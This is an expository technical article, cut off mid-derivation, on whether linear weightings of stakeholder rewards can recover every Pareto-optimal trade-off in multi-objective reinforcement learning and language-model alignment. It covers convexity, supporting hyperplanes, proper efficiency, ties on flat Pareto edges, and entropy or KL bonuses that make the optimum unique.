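# Can weighted sums of stakeholder rewards reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off?

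## Stakeholder rewards, achievable sets and Pareto-optimal trade-offs

Developers often train one AI system for several parties who want different things from it. Each party has a reward function, which assigns a number to each of the system's responses, higher for responses that suit the party better. Most training methods work with a single number per response, so the developer has to combine the rewards, usually by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. Different weights lead to different balances between the parties. Researchers disagree about whether every balance worth having corresponds to some choice of weights.

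A stakeholder can be a person, a group or a standard that somebody cares about, and the mathematics is the same in each case. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies group travel planning, where one itinerary has to serve everyone. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water over winter and spring for the irrigation season, while people on the shore want the lake's level to stay within a certain range, and a fuller lake floods more easily. In most work on language models, the reward functions measure qualities of a response, such as correctness, helpfulness or safety.

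### From a policy to a point in the plane

Suppose two friends ask a language model to plan their free afternoon. The first wants to see a museum and the second wants to go to the beach. Response A, an afternoon in the museum, earns 1 from the first friend's reward function and 0 from the second's, which we write as (1, 0). Response B, an afternoon at the beach, earns (0, 1).

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for how the system behaves in each situation. For a language model, it is a distribution over responses to each prompt. Language models usually sample their responses at random, so the same prompt can produce A one time and B the next. If the model returns A with probability p and B otherwise, the first friend's average reward is p and the second's is 1 − p. A policy's reward vector lists the average reward for each stakeholder. With two stakeholders, it is a point in the plane.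 For example, a model that returns A seven times in ten has the reward vector (0.7, 0.3).

Real models face many prompts, so the average must also run over prompts. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) defines it by averaging each reward function over prompts drawn from the distribution the model will meet and responses drawn from the model. Suppose half of the prompts are the one about the afternoon and the other half are questions about when the pharmacy opens, where a correct answer earns 1 from both friends and a wrong one earns 0. A model that returns A seven times in ten on the afternoon prompt and always gets the pharmacy question right has the reward vector (0.85, 0.65).

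Because the entries are averages, they can hide very different outcomes. The reward vector (0.5, 0.5) on the afternoon prompt describes a coin flip in which one friend gets everything and the other nothing, and no single response in that example is worth 0.5 to both. Whether a coin flip is acceptable depends on the case. For example, Hayes and colleagues remark that patients would probably object to a random choice between medicines.

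### What the model can achieve, and what is worth achieving

The policy class is the set of policies that a given model, training method and way of sampling can produce. The achievable set is the set of all reward vectors that policies in the class can achieve. For the afternoon prompt alone, if p can take any value from 0 to 1, the achievable set is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the developer makes the model always return its most likely response, p can only be 0 or 1, and the achievable set shrinks to two points. If the pharmacy prompt is added and all probabilities can vary freely again, the set becomes a filled rectangle with corners (0.5, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5).

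An achievable reward vector is Pareto optimal when no other achievable vector is at least as good for every stakeholder and better for at least one. A model that returns A seven times in ten but gets the pharmacy wrong half the time has an average reward vector of (0.6, 0.4). This is not Pareto optimal, because always getting the pharmacy right would give (0.85, 0.65), which is better for both friends. The vector (0.85, 0.65) is Pareto optimal because the pharmacy answer is already always right, so only changing p can raise one friend's average, and that lowers the other's.

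The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto-optimal reward vectors, and each of its points is one trade-off. In the rectangle, it is the edge from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1). On the afternoon prompt alone, the whole segment from A to B is the front, because no point on it is better for one friend without being worse for the other. All of these terms are relative to a policy class. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes on planning under uncertainty, therefore defines a policy as Pareto optimal *in* a class. A policy can be Pareto optimal in a small class but not in a larger class that contains a better policy.

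A looser condition is weak Pareto optimality, which an achievable reward vector satisfies when no other achievable vector is strictly better for every stakeholder. Suppose the friends ask for a restaurant, and the first eats anything while the second is vegetarian. A steakhouse gives them rewards of (1, 0), and a restaurant with a mixed menu gives them (1, 1). The steakhouse is weakly Pareto optimal because no restaurant gives the first friend more than 1. It is not Pareto optimal, because the mixed menu is better for the second friend without making the first worse off. This distinction matters when a weight is zero. With a weight of 1 on the first friend and 0 on the second, the two restaurants tie, and an optimiser may return the steakhouse.

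Most of the argument about weighted sums depends on the shape of the achievable set. A set is convex when it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The segment from A to B is convex, and so is the filled rectangle. The set containing only A and B is not convex, because it lacks points between them, such as (0.5, 0.5). The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it, so the hull of those two points is the segment that joins them. Researchers on multi-objective decision-making use "convex hull" more narrowly than geometers do, to mean the policies that are optimal for some choice of weights, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) note in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*.

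### Why developers use weighted sums

A weighted sum, also called a linear scalarisation, combines the rewards r₁ and r₂ into one score, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative, and at least one is positive. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals: the rewards are the kilos of each mineral, the weights are today's prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is what the output would sell for. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying them all by ten multiplies every score by ten and doesn't change which policy is best. By convention, the weights therefore add up to 1. With weights 0.6 and 0.4, response A scores 0.6 and response B scores 0.4.

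Weighted sums are attractive in practice because the combined number is an ordinary reward, so every method for training on one reward applies to it unchanged. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard algorithms require only that somebody combine the rewards beforehand. For example, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training language models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one, then subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. For several rewards, the standard approach described in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adds one step at the start, replacing each response's list of rewards with their weighted sum.

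A second convenience is easier to miss. Averaging and weighted addition can change places:

average of (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂) = w₁ × (average of r₁) + w₂ × (average of r₂)

The left side is what training maximises, response by response. The right side is a score for the policy's reward vector, which represents a trade-off between the stakeholders. Kim and colleagues build on this identity and add a KL penalty, as is usual in practice. This penalty grows as the policy's distribution moves away from that of a reference model.

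Other ways of combining rewards lack this property. The product of the two rewards, for example, is 0 for both A and B, so every policy that mixes them gets the same average score in training. But the product of the *average* rewards is p(1 − p), which is highest for the coin flip. A developer who wanted the coin flip for that reason could not get it by using the product as the reward in a standard algorithm. Roijers and colleagues point out that in tasks with many steps, a weighted sum of total rewards equals the total of the weighted sums at each step, so the combined reward still adds up over time, as standard methods require.

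Weighted sums are widely used. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which argues against them, calls them the dominant practical workaround when no single policy maximises every reward. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) likewise describe standard practice as fixing one set of weights and training the policy to maximise the average weighted reward. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the weights one developer used, 0.8 for the accuracy of the answer and 0.2 for its format.

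The reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper on safety training, is an exception. It scores a response for both helpfulness and safety, but truly unsafe content earns zero however helpful it is. A weighted sum with a positive weight on helpfulness can't do this, because it would still give an unsafe response credit for being helpful.

The weights also have to stay fixed, which is not guaranteed when another language model does the scoring. Zheng and colleagues asked such a judge to weight each traveller and rate each one's satisfaction, then showed it reworded versions of the same plan. The judge's weights drifted, even though the correct weights were the same for every version. With eight travellers, the drift alone moved a plan's score by 14% of a standard deviation on average, and by 38% at the 95th percentile. Zheng and colleagues instead set the weights from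 the travellers' request before scoring any plan.

Hayes and colleagues make the more basic objection that choosing weights is "semi-blind", because developers tend to guess some weights, train a policy, look at its behaviour and guess again. This leaves engineers to decide trade-offs that the people affected should decide. Doubling the weight on an objective also does not necessarily double the policy's performance on it. Better search could reduce the guessing, but it could only find trade-offs that some choice of weights can produce.

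### Three meanings of "recover"

The claim that weighted sums can recover every trade-off can mean three things. The first is that for each point on the Pareto front, some weights make it an optimum, so that no achievable reward vector scores higher, though others may tie with it. The second is stronger: some weights make the point the *only* optimum. The third is that a real training run with those weights ends up at that point. Responses A and B are enough to show that the answer can differ between the three.

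With weights w₁ and w₂, a policy that returns A with probability p scores w₁p + w₂(1 − p). For weights 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1, so always returning A is the only optimum. Training should find this policy if the starting model produces A often enough for training to reinforce it.

Suppose the friends want the coin flip, (0.5, 0.5). Unequal weights make pure A or pure B the best choice, so only equal weights can make the coin flip optimal. Under equal weights, every policy scores 0.5, whatever p is. The coin flip is therefore optimal, but so is every other point on the segment, and no weights make it the only optimum.

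Under GRPO with equal weights, every response in the group scores 0.5, so the standard deviation is zero. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* sets the standardised score to zero in that case, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. If the model started out returning A nine times in ten, this reward would not move it towards the coin flip the friends want, even though the developer has found the right weights.

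Researchers disagree about how much of the Pareto front weighted sums can reach. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Haoye Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove that the achievable set is convex in a standard model of sequential decisions, and conclude that weighted sums are "not the bottleneck" in finding Pareto-optimal policies. They claim only that suitable weights exist for every point on the front, and add that some of these policies are numerically impossible to obtain in practice. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Yining Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) say that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, and that this matters especially in language-model training.

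## What the supporting hyperplane theorem proves

When an achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point in it maximises some weighted sum. This follows easily from the supporting hyperplane theorem, a basic result about convex sets.

### The theorem

A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a flat sheet in three, and the equivalent in higher dimensions. It supports a set at a point if it passes through the point and the whole set lies on one side of it. For example, a ruler held against the rim of a plate touches the rim, and the plate lies entirely on one side. The theorem states that a convex set has a supporting hyperplane at every point of its boundary. If someone breaks a piece out of the plate, the plate is no longer convex, and no ruler can touch the deepest point of the gap without crossing the plate.

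In symbols, take a convex set and a point z on its boundary. There is a list of numbers w = (w₁, …, wₙ), not all zero, such that every point y in the set satisfies

w₁y₁ + … + wₙyₙ ≤ w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ

The two sides are usually abbreviated w·y and w·z. The vector w, called the normal, is perpendicular to the hyperplane and points away from the set.

So z maximises the weighted sum with weights w over the set, but the theorem allows w to have negative entries. At the bottom of the plate, for example, the normal w is (0, −1), and maximising that sum would mean making the second stakeholder as badly off as possible. We therefore have to prove that, at a Pareto-optimal point, we can choose a normal with no negative entries.

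### From a Pareto-optimal point to its weights

Let C be a convex achievable set and z a Pareto-optimal reward vector in it. For example, C could be the rectangle from the afternoon and pharmacy prompts, whose front is the edge from (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 1), and z could be (0.85, 0.65).

Let G be the set of all points that are strictly better than z for every stakeholder, whether or not the model can achieve them. In the example, G contains every point whose first entry is above 0.85 and whose second is above 0.65. G is convex because any weighted average of two points in G is also strictly better than z for every stakeholder.

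C and G have no point in common. A common point would be achievable and better than z for every stakeholder, so z would not be Pareto optimal.

We now use Hermann Minkowski's hyperplane separation theorem, which implies the supporting hyperplane theorem. If two convex sets have no point in common, some hyperplane separates them. So there is a nonzero vector w and a number c such that w·y ≤ c for every y in C and w·g ≥ c for every g in G.

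This hyperplane passes through z. Since z is in C, w·z is at most c. Adding a tiny amount to each entry of z gives points in G as close to z as we like, so w·z is also at least c. Hence w·z = c, and no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than z.

No entry of w can be negative. Suppose w₁ were negative. Raising the first entry of any point g in G keeps the point in G, because it only gets better for the first stakeholder. But w·g falls as that entry rises and eventually drops below c, which contradicts the separation. The same argument works for every other entry. Dividing w by the sum of its entries therefore gives non-negative weights that add up to 1, and z maximises the weighted sum with those weights.

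In the example, the separating line contains the points whose entries add up to 1.5. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the weighted sum at z is 0.75. Every other point on the rectangle's upper-right edge has the same weighted sum, so z is an optimum but not the only one. The weights also give an exchange rate, since moving along the line takes one unit of reward from one friend for each unit the other gains.

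G is necessary because a point can have several supporting lines, and some of their normals can't serve as weights. At the corner (1, 0.5), for example, one supporting line has the normal (1, −0.5), which has a negative entry. Separating the rectangle from G leaves only the normals without negative entries, such as (0.6, 0.4).

The proof starts from z and then finds the weights. It shows that suitable weights exist for each trade-off but gives a developer no way to find them without knowing the trade-off first.

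### Where the proof needs convexity

Only the separation step uses the convexity of C. Suppose a model always gives the same response to the afternoon prompt, and it can learn to give A, B or a new response D. D is a hurried visit to both the museum and the beach, and it earns (0.4, 0.4). D is Pareto optimal because A is worse for the second friend and B is worse for the first. As before, the region G above and to the right of D is convex and contains no achievable point.

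But no line separates G from the three responses. With weights that add up to 1, D always scores 0.4. The larger weight is at least 0.5, so A or B scores at least 0.5. D is therefore an unsupported point, a trade-off that no weighted sum selects.

Convexity is sufficient but not necessary to rule out unsupported points. If the model can learn only A and B, the achievable set is not convex, yet each point maximises a weighted sum.

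### Four results about weights and optima

In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Julien Grand-Clément sets out the relation between weights and Pareto optimality in a theorem with four parts.

1. For any non-negative weights, not all zero, every optimum is weakly Pareto optimal.
2. If all the weights are strictly positive, every optimum is Pareto optimal.
3. If the achievable set is convex, every weakly Pareto-optimal policy is an optimum for some non-negative weights.
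4. If the achievable set is a polytope, every Pareto-optimal policy is an optimum for some strictly positive weights.

A polytope is the convex hull of finitely many points, so it has corners and flat sides, like the rectangle.

Parts 1 and 2 hold for every achievable set, convex or not. A policy that was strictly better for everyone would have a higher weighted sum, so an optimum must be weakly Pareto optimal. If all the weights are positive, an improvement for just one stakeholder raises the sum, which gives part 2. Part 3 follows from the separation argument above, which used only that nothing achievable is strictly better than z for everyone.

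The proof of part 4 uses linear programming, the theory of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Let z be Pareto optimal, and consider maximising the unweighted sum of rewards over all achievable vectors that give each stakeholder i at least zᵢ. The only such vector is z, because any other would show that z is not Pareto optimal. By the duality theorem of linear programming, there are multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that z remains optimal when we drop the requirement that each stakeholder i receives at least zᵢ and add λᵢ times that stakeholder's reward to the objective. The new objective is a weighted sum in which stakeholder i has weight 1 + λᵢ, so every weight is at least 1.

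Parts 2 and 4 together imply that, for polytopes, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly the optima for strictly positive weights. This equivalence can fail for convex sets with curved boundaries. *Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) explains that strictly positive weights can then miss some Pareto-optimal points, while allowing zero weights can include points that are not Pareto optimal.

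### Why zero weights matter

Suppose the achievable set is the unit disc, which contains all points within distance 1 of (0, 0). Its Pareto front is the quarter of the circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Each point on the circle has only one supporting line, the tangent, whose normal lies along the radius to that point. For example, (0.6, 0.8) maximises the weighted sum only when the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4.

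At the point (1, 0) the tangent is vertical, so the weights have to be (1, 0). Any positive weight on the second stakeholder moves the optimum up the circle. So no strictly positive weights select the point (1, 0), even though it is Pareto optimal.

On the disc itself, the optimum with the zero weight is still Pareto optimal, because (1, 0) is the only point where the first stakeholder gets 1. Che and colleagues show more generally that in a closed set whose boundary has no straight parts, every optimum for non-negative weights is Pareto optimal. Suppose some achievable v were at least as good for everyone as an optimum u, and better for someone. The midpoint between u and v would score at least as high as u and would lie inside the set, not on its boundary. We could then move a little further and improve everyone's reward, which would give a higher score than u, so u could not be an optimum.

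We can add to the disc the square of points whose first entry is between 0 and 1 and whose second is between −1 and 0. This fills out the disc's lower-right quarter, and the enlarged set is still convex. The Pareto front doesn't change, because (1, 0) is at least as good for both stakeholders as anything in the square. But the enlarged set has a straight vertical edge from (1, 0) down to (1, −1), and every point on that edge is optimal for weights (1, 0). As in the restaurant example, an optimiser may then return a point that is only weakly Pareto optimal, even (1, −1), the worst possible result for the second stakeholder. No other weights select the point (1, 0), so changing the weights can't avoid the tie and still select that point.

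The same shape can arise when people divide goods. Che and colleagues give an example in which two people divide one unit of cake and one unit of tea. The first person's reward is their amount of cake. The second person's reward is their amount of tea plus the square root of their amount of cake. One Pareto-optimal division gives all the cake to the first person and all the tea to the second, for rewards of (1, 1). With weights (1, 0), however, giving both goods to the first person produces the same weighted sum, though the second person's reward is then 0.

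A positive weight on the second person prevents this waste but also moves some of the cake, because the square root rises so steeply at zero that the first crumbs are always worth transferring. With weights 0.9 and 0.1, the optimum gives the second person about 0.3% of the cake. The problem arises because only one person values the tea. Che and colleagues prove that if everyone's reward is concave and rises with every good, non-negative weights select exactly the Pareto-optimal divisions.

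Che and colleagues' general solution is to apply weights in rounds. On the enlarged disc, the first round uses weights (1, 0) and keeps the whole vertical edge. The second round uses strictly positive weights, such as (0.5, 0.5), but compares only the points on that edge, so it selects the point (1, 0). They prove that in any closed convex set, a point is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some sequence of such rounds, with non-negative weights in each round and strictly positive weights in the last. The sequence never needs more rounds than there are stakeholders. A developer can't carry out this procedure by training once on a fixed weighted reward.

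### Bounded exchange rates

The point (1, 0) on the disc maximizes a weighted sum only if the second stakeholder's weight is zero. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.28) gains 0.28 for the second stakeholder and loses 0.04 for the first, so the gain is 7 times the loss. Moving only to about (0.9998, 0.02) gains 0.02 and loses 0.0002, a ratio of 100. The ratio grows without limit as the step shrinks, so for any positive weight on the second stakeholder, a small enough step increases the weighted sum.

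Geoffrion (1967), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, called the points where this does not happen *properly efficient* ("efficient" means Pareto optimal). A Pareto-optimal point z is properly efficient if there is a number M such that whenever an achievable point gives some stakeholder more than z does, it gives some other stakeholder less, and the gain is at most M times that loss. This means that nobody can gain a great deal while everyone who loses out loses almost nothing.

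Geoffrion proved that an optimum for strictly positive weights is always properly efficient, whether or not the achievable set is convex. With n stakeholders, M can be n − 1 times the largest ratio between two weights. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give M = 2 × 2.5 = 5. If one stakeholder could gain more than five times what each of the others loses, the weighted sum would rise, so the starting point would not be an optimum. For two stakeholders, the bound is the larger weight divided by the smaller. At (0.6, 0.8) on the disc it is 4/3, which is also the exchange rate along the tangent.

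If the achievable set is convex, the converse also holds, so the properly efficient points are exactly the optima for strictly positive weights. Without convexity, the converse can fail. The hurried visit D, at (0.4, 0.4), is properly efficient because switching to A or B gives one friend 0.6 more and the other 0.4 less, a ratio of 1.5, but no weights select it.

This also explains why polytopes are easier. A polytope has finitely many flat sides, so exchange rates along its front cannot rise without limit. Weidner (2017), in *Proper Efficiency and Cone Efficiency*, notes that for linear problems every Pareto-optimal point is properly efficient, which fits part 4 of Grand-Clément's theorem. Curved sets cause the same difficulty in social choice theory, where researchers ask when a society's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*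 (2025), which studies sums that hold only approximately, shows that a version of the strong Pareto principle does not guarantee that every weight is strictly positive, and attributes this to Pareto-optimal points that are not proper.

Geoffrion thought very little is lost by giving up the points that are not properly efficient. He argued that if one party still wants more and can gain enormously compared with what the others lose, staying put "certainly seems undesirable". This is convincing when the stakeholders' claims are of a similar kind, but less so when one reward has strict priority. For example, a developer might want the safest possible model and, among equally safe ones, the most helpful. If the first reward is safety and the second is helpfulness, this developer would choose the point (1, 0) and would not trade any safety for helpfulness, however large the gain.

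### Getting close with strictly positive weights

Even then, strictly positive weights can get as close as the developer likes. On the disc, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 select the point (0.99995, 0.0101), which gives the first stakeholder only 0.00005 less than (1, 0). Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that in a convex set that is compact, meaning bounded and including its boundary, every Pareto-optimal point is a limit of points that are optimal for strictly positive weights. Mathematicians call these optima *dense* in the front. Economists read the weights as prices, so every optimal allocation of goods is close to one that some system of prices supports.

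*ABB Theorems* (Daniilidis, De Bernardi and Miglierina, 2024) sketches a proof that again uses separation, but with a slightly wider region in place of G. For two stakeholders, the proof starts with a Pareto-optimal point z and a small positive number δ. It widens the quarter-plane above and to the right of z to include changes in which one stakeholder gains and the other loses up to δ times as much. The wider region may contain achievable points other than z. From the achievable points in this region, the proof picks a point x that no other achievable point improves on, even if changes with these small losses count as improvements.

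Separating the achievable set from the wider region at x gives weights for which every acceptable change scores at least zero. One such change is a gain of 1 for the first stakeholder and a loss of δ for the second, so w₁ ≥ δw₂. Swapping the two stakeholders gives w₂ ≥ δw₁. Since the weights are not both zero, both are positive. As δ shrinks towards zero, the wider region shrinks back to the original quarter-plane, where z is the only achievable point, so the chosen points x move towards z.

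The converse of the theorem is false for more than two stakeholders, because a limit of optima for strictly positive weights can fail to be Pareto optimal. Che and colleagues show this with a set that resembles a tilted cone. It is the convex hull of the point (0, 1, 1) and an arc of the unit circle at height zero that ends at (0, 1, 0). Points on the arc near this end are optima for strictly positive weights. For example, (0.28, 0.96, 0) is an optimum for weights in the ratio 28 : 96 : 3. These points converge to (0, 1, 0), but (0, 1, 1) is better for the third stakeholder and no worse for the others. A developer who makes the weights more and more uneven can therefore approach a point where one stakeholder could gain without any loss to the others. This cannot happen with two stakeholders and a closed convex set.

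The density result can fail in infinite-dimensional spaces, where Daniilidis and colleagues construct a counterexample. This failure cannot occur with a finite list of stakeholders, because the space of rewards has one dimension per stakeholder.

### A weaker condition than convexity

The separation argument works whenever the achievable set becomes convex after we add every point that is no better for any stakeholder than some achievable point. Every Pareto-optimal point then maximises a weighted sum, even if the original set is not convex. Dents in the part of the boundary that faces away from the Pareto front don't matter, because no Pareto-optimal point lies there.

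Enlarging the set does not change the Pareto front. Each added point is at least as bad for everyone as some achievable point, so it could beat a Pareto-optimal point only if that achievable point did too, which is impossible. A Pareto-optimal point z therefore stays Pareto optimal in the enlarged set, and the separation theorem gives non-negative weights for which z has the highest score there. z also has the highest score in the original set, which is part of the enlarged one. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) contains a proof of this form for policies that affect two groups. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states the weighted-sum theorem for fronts that are "cone convex", a term for the same condition.

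For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable setting x between 0 and 1, and its reward vector is (x, 1 − x²). The achievable set is a curve, which is not convex because the straight line between any two of its points runs below it. Adding all the points below and to the left of the curve produces a convex region, so varying the weights in the sum can reach every point on the curve. With equal weights, the sum of the rewards is x + 1 − x², which is highest at x = 0.5, where the reward vector is (0.5, 0.75).

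Geoffrion's theorem on strictly positive weights also covers this case. He assumed that the set of options is convex and that each reward is a concave function of the option. An option halfway between two others then gives each stakeholder at least the average of the two rewards, so the enlarged set is convex. Weidner shows that adding the worse points does not change which points are properly efficient. Every setting above 0 in the example is therefore optimal for some strictly positive weights. At x = 0 the curve is flat, so the first stakeholder's weight has to be zero.

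The condition means that for every point on the line segment between any two achievable reward vectors, some achievable vector is at least as good for every stakeholder. The three responses to the afternoon prompt fail this condition because the midpoint of A and B is (0.5, 0.5) and D gives only (0.4, 0.4).

Holtzman and Halkin introduced a related condition, directional convexity, in 1966. A set is directionally convex if we can reach it from any point of its convex hull by moving in one fixed direction. When that direction makes no stakeholder worse off, the set passes the test above. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes directional convexity as slightly weaker than convexity and credits Lin (1976) with proving that it lets weighted sums reach the whole front.

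## Why the right weights may not return the wanted trade-off

Convexity guarantees that every Pareto-optimal trade-off maximises the weighted sum for some choice of weights. Training with those weights can still produce a different trade-off, because many may tie for the highest sum and the optimiser only has to find one of them.

### Corners and edges

Suppose the model learns a third response to the afternoon prompt, E, which suggests a trip to a small museum on the beach and earns (0.7, 0.7). If the model can choose among A, B and E with any probabilities, the achievable set is the triangle with those three corners. Its Pareto front consists of the edges from A to E and from E to B.

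Let w be the weight on the first friend and 1 − w the weight on the second. Then A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and E scores 0.7 for every w. E is therefore the only optimum when w is between 0.3 and 0.7, so a developer who tries 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65 gets E each time. A is the only optimum when w is above 0.7, and B is the only optimum when w is below 0.3.

Suppose the friends want (0.85, 0.35), halfway between A and E. This trade-off is Pareto optimal, but it is an optimum of the weighted sum only when w is exactly 0.7. At that weight, A, E and every mixture of them score 0.7, so which one training returns depends on where it started and on chance. Raising w from 0.69 to 0.71 moves the only optimum from E to A, and the second friend's reward drops from 0.7 to 0.

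Near the tie, different trade-offs also get almost the same score. At w = 0.69, A scores only 0.01 less than E, so a training run that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score could have stopped anywhere on the edge between them. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, describe the same two problems for convex sets in general. A whole face of the set can be optimal, which leaves the target ambiguous, and small changes in the weights can make the solution jump.

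### Exposed points

A point is *exposed* if it is the only maximiser of some linear function over the set, so an exact optimiser of that function has to return it. In the triangle, only A, B and E are exposed.

An *extreme* point is one that does not lie strictly between two other points of the set. Every exposed point is extreme, because if a point lay between two others, its score would lie between theirs, and at least one of them would score at least as high. In a polytope, every extreme point is also exposed, and these points are exactly the corners. If a set has a curved boundary, some of its extreme points may not be exposed.

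For example, take the convex hull of the unit disc and the point (1, 0.5). Its Pareto front starts at (0, 1), follows the circle to (0.6, 0.8), and continues along a straight edge to (1, 0.5). The edge is tangent to the circle, so the front has no kink at (0.6, 0.8). That point is extreme, but its only supporting line contains the whole edge. The corresponding weights, 3/7 and 4/7, give (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0.5) the same score, so no weights make (0.6, 0.8) the only optimum.

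This failure matters little in practice, because the developer can get as close to (0.6, 0.8) as they like by choosing a first weight just below 3/7, which returns a nearby point on the arc. Points in the middle of an edge are much harder to approximate. In the triangle, every first weight other than 0.7 returns a corner at least 0.38 away from (0.85, 0.35).

### An example with two states

Lu and colleagues show the same problem in a small example with sequential decisions. An agent moves between two states, with an even chance of staying or switching at every step, whatever action it takes. In the first state, one action earns (1, 5) and the other earns (5, 1). In the second state, one action earns (10, 1) and the other earns (5, 2). Each reward counts half as much as it would have one step earlier.

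The actions don't affect the movement, so for an agent that starts in the first state, a policy's value is 1.5 times its average reward in the first state plus 0.5 times its average reward in the second. The four deterministic policies have the values (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (12.5, 2) and (10, 2.5). Random policies fill in the parallelogram with these corners. The Pareto front runs from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and then to (12.5, 2).

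A first weight below 1/6 returns the first of these three corners, one between 1/6 and 1/2 returns the second, and one above 1/2 returns the third. All other points on the front need a first weight of exactly 1/6 or 1/2 and an agent that acts at random in one of the states.

Lu and colleagues conclude that algorithms based on weighted sums miss most of the front for two reasons. First, most reinforcement learning algorithms tend to produce policies without randomness. This is harmless with a single reward, because some policy of this kind is always optimal, but almost all Pareto-optimal values for several rewards require random policies. Second, for almost all weights, the weighted sum is highest only at a corner. The developer usually doesn't know the exceptional weights, and a tiny error in them leads back to a corner. Errors in the estimated values have a similar effect because they tilt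 the edges slightly, which changes the weights that produce a tie.

They trained an existing algorithm, a multi-objective Q-network, on this example. A Q-network estimates the long-run reward of each action, and this one also takes the weights as input. Its estimates fluctuated around the corners and moved smoothly between the two upper corners as the weights changed, although the true optimum jumps.

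### A bonus for randomness

To fix this, Lu and colleagues add the same bonus, α × f, to every stakeholder's reward. Here α is a positive number and f is a strongly concave function of the agent's action probabilities. "Strongly concave" means that the value of f at the average of two distributions exceeds the average of its values at each, by a margin that grows with the squared distance between the distributions. They use entropy as f, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

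The bonus removes ties. Suppose two policies were both optimal but behaved differently in some state that the agent reaches. A third policy could average their action distributions in that state. It would earn the average of their immediate rewards there, but more than the average of their bonuses. It would therefore score higher, so the first two could not have been optimal.

Lu and colleagues prove that with the bonus, each choice of positive weights has exactly one optimal value, which changes continuously with the weights, and that varying the weights reaches every point on the new front. The bonus replaces the flat edges with curves, so each point has its own tangent.

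In the two-state example with α = 0.5, setting the first weight to 0.45, 0.5 or 0.55 makes the agent choose (1, 5) in the first state with probability 0.69, 0.5 or 0.31. With α = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.98, 0.5 and 0.02, which is already close to a jump.

The bonus makes the agent optimise a slightly different objective. With α = 0.5 and equal weights, the agent also takes the worse action in the second state 1.8% of the time. Its value without the bonus is about (9.46, 5.01). These entries add up to 14.46, while points on the nearby edge add up to 14.5, so another policy would be better for both stakeholders. A smaller α reduces this loss but makes the optimum more sensitive to the weights.

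### CAPQL and its results

Lu and colleagues used this idea to build an algorithm called concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning (CAPQL). It extends soft actor-critic, a standard method that already includes an entropy bonus. One network estimates the long-run rewards and another chooses the actions, and both take the weights as an input. Each training step samples weights and updates the networks for them, so one pair of networks learns policies for a range of weights.

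They tested CAPQL on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and Humanoid), each with two to four rewards, such as moving forward and using little force. They trained each method five times with different random seeds and evaluated it throughout training on ten randomly sampled weight sets. CAPQL earned a higher average weighted reward than the earlier methods on all four robots and learned faster.

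Part of this advantage is unrelated to ties. Two of the three competing methods could only handle a finite list of actions, so Lu and colleagues restricted them to five values per joint, or two for Humanoid. The third method, which they adapted to continuous actions, is the fairest comparison. CAPQL's results varied far less between random seeds than this method's, which fits the theory that jumps in the target make training unstable.

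The best bonus strength differed a lot between tasks, with α = 0.2 used for Hopper but only 0.005 for Humanoid. In a comparison of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8 on Hopper, larger values made training faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8.

These tests measure how well CAPQL maximises weighted sums, but are less informative about how much of the front it covers. They also use only weights within 22.5 degrees of equal weights, which for two rewards limits each weight to between about 0.29 and 0.71. Kubo and colleagues later described CAPQL's coverage of the front as biased. In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), relabelling the agent's stored experience with other weights improved CAPQL's hypervolume on most of six tasks, but the original CAPQL did better on HalfCheetah. Hypervolume measures coverage by the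 size of the region between the policies' reward vectors and a fixed bad reference point. So even when each set of weights has a unique optimum, a network may not learn all of these optima equally well.

### The KL penalty has the same effect

Developers of language models usually get a similar bonus without intending to, because they already train with a KL penalty. For one prompt, let r(y) be the weighted reward of response y, let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives it, and let π₀(y) be its probability under the reference model. Training maximises

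average of r − β × KL(π, π₀)

where β is a positive number and KL(π, π₀) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). To find the optimum, define a new distribution

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

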